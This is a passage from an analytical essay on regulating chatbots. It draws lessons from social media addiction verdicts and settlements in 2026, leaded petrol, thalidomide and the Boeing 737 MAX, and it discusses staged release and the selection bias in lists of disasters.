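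Scientists still disagree about the harm from social media. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. But there is some evidence of harm from Facebook, which reached American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that mental health worsened slightly where Facebook arrived. The data came from health surveys that colleges were already conducting, so Facebook could have arranged a similar comparison at the time.

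American courts began to reach decisions in 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. After deliberating for more than 40 hours, the jurors decided that both companies had been negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). They awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). It was the second verdict against Meta in two days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026).

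Meta and Google both rejected the verdict. Google told Fox Business that YouTube was a responsibly built streaming platform (*Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

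The largest payment came from a settlement in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Before another trial in Los Angeles that autumn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers on confidential terms. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a child-safety campaigner who thinks Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. But a company may also settle because juries are unpredictable, so the settlements are weak evidence about what the documents contain.

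The Los Angeles verdict is compatible with the National Academies' conclusion. The jurors had to decide whether two products were a substantial factor in one woman's illness. A product can seriously harm a small number of people and still have little effect on the average teenager.

### Where the comparisons with chatbots hold

| Case | What people knew before wide release | Who did the early research | How the harm came to light | Time from release to a major response |
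|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Lead was poisonous, but the effect of small amounts was unclear | Mostly the industry | Independent research | About 50 years |
| Thalidomide | Little about its effects in pregnancy | The manufacturers | Doctors noticed rare birth defects | 5 years, to the US law |
| 737 MAX | A test pilot had struggled in a simulator | Boeing, partly on the FAA's behalf | Two crashes | 22 months, to the grounding |
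| Social media | Little about its effects on teenagers | The companies, privately, and outside academics | Leaks, outside research and lawsuits | About 20 years, to the first verdicts |

The response was quickest where the harm was sudden and obvious. Chatbots could cause both sudden and gradual harm. A death after a long conversation can lead to a lawsuit within months, but a gradual loss of writing skills might take as long to establish as the effects of lead did.

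Leaded petrol is a good comparison for slow effects and for the danger of letting an industry fund most of the research on its own product. Henderson's warning anticipated the Collingridge dilemma by more than half a century. But a chatbot's effects are harder to measure than lead in blood, and many of its users benefit from it, whereas a child gets no benefit from breathing lead. Outsiders can also test a chatbot without the developer's money or permission, as they did in the audits of delusional and suicidal conversations.

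Testing before sale is most developed for medicines, but it depends on a drug having a defined use and a measurable outcome. A trial can establish whether a blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure. For a general-purpose chatbot, a regulator would first have to decide which of its many uses to test and what counts as success. Developing a drug also typically takes eight to twelve years, and a chatbot developer might replace its model dozens of times in that period. The comparison works better for chatbots sold for one purpose. A school could reasonably ask for evidence that a mathematics tutoring chatbot improves exam results, just as a doctor expects evidence that a drug works.

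Danzon and Keuffel report that even drug trials with 70,000 people can also miss very rare harms, using the example of a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Wardell therefore wanted the FDA to release some drugs earlier, but only to doctors or hospitals equipped to monitor patients. In the 1970s Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a similar "conditional release", in which only approved doctors could use certain new drugs while researchers collected more evidence. A staged release of a chatbot to schools or clinics could work the same way.

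A long delay like the drug lag would have kept an AI tutor from the pupils in Sierra Leone who learned more with one, but it might have helped the university students whose grades fell with a different one. Nobody knows before a trial which of the two tutors a new product will resemble, so neither early nor late release is automatically the cautious choice.

An aircraft needs a regulator's certificate, but no regulator in the United States or Europe has to certify a general-purpose chatbot as safe before the public can use it. Investigators can also usually find the cause of a plane crash, whereas loneliness has many causes. The Boeing case is most useful as a warning about how companies handle information. People inside Boeing had found the problem, but their findings did not reach those who could have stopped the plane. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in April 2025, when OpenAI's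 testers sensed that something was wrong with an update and managers released it anyway. If governments introduce certification for chatbots, the developers' own staff will probably do much of the certifying, because they know the models best. They would then face the same conflict of interest as the FAA's delegates at Boeing.

Social media is the closest comparison. Its possible effects are also diffuse, its users include millions of teenagers, and its owners earn more when people spend more time on it. Chatbot developers have some of the same incentives. OpenAI, for example, is interested in whether users return. Google and Meta, which own social media platforms, now make chatbots too.

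Chatbots differ from Instagram in important ways. Teenagers on Instagram compare themselves with their friends and would lose touch with them by leaving, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private and most people use chatbots for practical tasks. These conversations also leave transcripts, so a family that sues can show a jury exactly what the chatbot wrote, which is much easier than tracing an illness to years of scrolling. And OpenAI published its research on users' emotional wellbeing itself, whereas Instagram's internal research became public through a leak.

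But chatbot developers had a precedent that Facebook lacked in 2006. Newspapers had been discussing Facebook's internal research for more than a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so developers had good reason to ask how chatbots would affect teenagers, even though they could not have known the answer.

### Why a list of disasters misleads

These four cases are a biased sample because people remember them for something that went wrong, or that many believe went wrong. Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, 900 under strong commercial pressure and 100 without it, and 1% of each group turn out to be disasters. Nine of the ten disasters will have been launched under strong commercial pressure, even though the pressure made no difference. To find out whether pressure matters, researchers would also need to study products that companies rushed out but that caused no harm, and products that they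 launched slowly.

The sample also leaves out people who suffered because a useful product arrived late. Seidman observes that politicians respond to visible victims. A family can testify about a drug that injured their child, but the relatives of someone who died because a drug had not been approved may never know it existed. In 1974, an FDA commissioner complained that he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a new drug. Harm from delayed chatbots is likely to be hard to see too, because a pupil who failed an exam when a good chatbot tutor came out a year late would have no transcript to use as evidence in court.

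Internal company records are less vulnerable to this bias when they show why people made a decision. Boeing's 2013 minutes are strong evidence because employees wrote down, years before the crashes, that calling MCAS a new function could mean more scrutiny and training. The timing of thalidomide's release is much weaker evidence, because a company with no competitors could also have failed to test a sedative in pregnancy.
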